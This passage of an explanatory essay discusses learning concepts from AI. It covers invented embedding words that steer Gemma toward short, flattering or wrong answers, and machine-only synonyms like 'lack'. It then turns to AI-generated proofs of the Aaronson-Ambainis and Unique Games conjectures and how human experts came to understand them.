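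On 100 new questions, the word for one-sentence answers cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to about two. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed 98% of the gap. Words for flattering answers and for wrong answers closed at least as large a share of their gaps, while a word for long answers closed only 36%. The average across seven such words was 92%. Gemma could also follow instructions that combined two of the words, which suggests that they worked somewhat like real vocabulary.

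The researchers already knew what a short or flattering answer was, so they did not learn these concepts from the model. The model probably did not learn them from the researchers either. Nothing in it changed except one embedding, so it must already have been able to write short and flattering answers. Gemma acquired a name for something it could already do, which is almost the reverse of a placeholder, since the concept was there before the word.

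People might learn something by asking the model what an invented word means. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on descriptions. The result is impressive, but the description is not quite right, since an answer can be complete and coherent and still be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues tested descriptions by replacing the invented word in the instruction with them. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves.

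A description that works on a model can still mislead a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of an invented word for one-sentence answers, it listed "lack". They then asked it to "give me a lack answer", and its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief", and the researchers call it a machine-only synonym.

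One of their words comes closer to naming a concept that people don't have. They trained it on answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. The researchers could produce many such answers without being able to say what they had in common, much as Schut and colleagues could with chess positions. But the scores measure what models write when given the word. To test whether people can learn it, one could show them a few dozen of these answers labelled with the word, then ask them to pick out the answers it fits from new pairs.

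### A proof that experts could follow

Mathematicians have an advantage over the chess players, because a proof sets out the reasoning behind its conclusion. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in about 2009. Four experts worked through the proof and wrote their own account of it, so they learned from a machine without a lesson designed for them.

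The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are bits, each either 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to switches, and gives this example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all 16 settings. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. For x₃ it is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is the average of 0.04 and 0, or 0.02. The influence of x₂ is the same. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that at least one bit always has a fair amount of influence, and that this amount depends on how widely the polynomial varies and on its degree (the largest number of bits it multiplies together),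 but not on the total number of bits.

This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer outputs yes, after reading its input T times, is a polynomial of this kind with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat. Once no influential bits are left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate the probability of a yes. So for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result does not affect Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, because that algorithm depends on a repeating pattern in its input.

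The proof seems to have needed a new argument more than new concepts. The conjecture's terms, such as influence and degree, mean what they meant in 2009. PSI traces the proof to ideas of Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, of David Reimer and of others, and the experts told the company that it "draws on and extends several lines of work". Their account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), divides the argument into four main steps and connects each one to existing research. It includes tools with unfamiliar names, such as fractional certificates and a routing lemma, but unlike students of heat, the reader doesn't have to give up an old concept to learn them.

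PSI's proof passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every step, but this doesn't settle whether the proof needed new concepts. Each definition in a Lean proof reduces to earlier ones, so in a formal sense the old vocabulary could always express the result. Density can also be defined in terms of earlier concepts, yet children find it hard to learn. The speed with which experts understood the proof is better evidence. They had proved a special case of the conjecture in August, and by the day after PSI's announcement they had finished an exposition of the full proof. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks, so they may have had it that long too, but even a few weeks is fast for a change in basic concepts.

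The exposition is also better evidence of understanding than any of the chess scores. Blanc and colleagues reorganised the proof, accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the main ideas clearer, gave a simple proof of one special case, and compared an inequality in the original proof with an earlier conjecture by Lovett and Zhang. People who had only checked the steps could not easily have done this. But they used Anthropic's public models in the process, so the text alone doesn't show how much they could have done unaided. They were also learning something close to what they already knew, which is probably why they learned it so well.

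Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it. He can use the theorem in his own work, much as an engineer can use a formula, while leaving the reasons for it to the people who studied the proof.

An AI proof from the previous month may be a harder case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture for many years. Aaronson reported on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that she found the proof used "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those known to researchers in the field, and that she called it "alien craziness". When she asked an AI model what one part of the construction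 achieved, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs released that day seemed to have a human reader who understood them yet.

These were first impressions, and Moshkovitz blamed much of the difficulty on terrible writing. She also still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. A strange construction in a badly written paper may seem ordinary once someone explains it well. Complexity theorists could only confirm that the code works, or they could learn when to use it and prove something with it that the machine had not.
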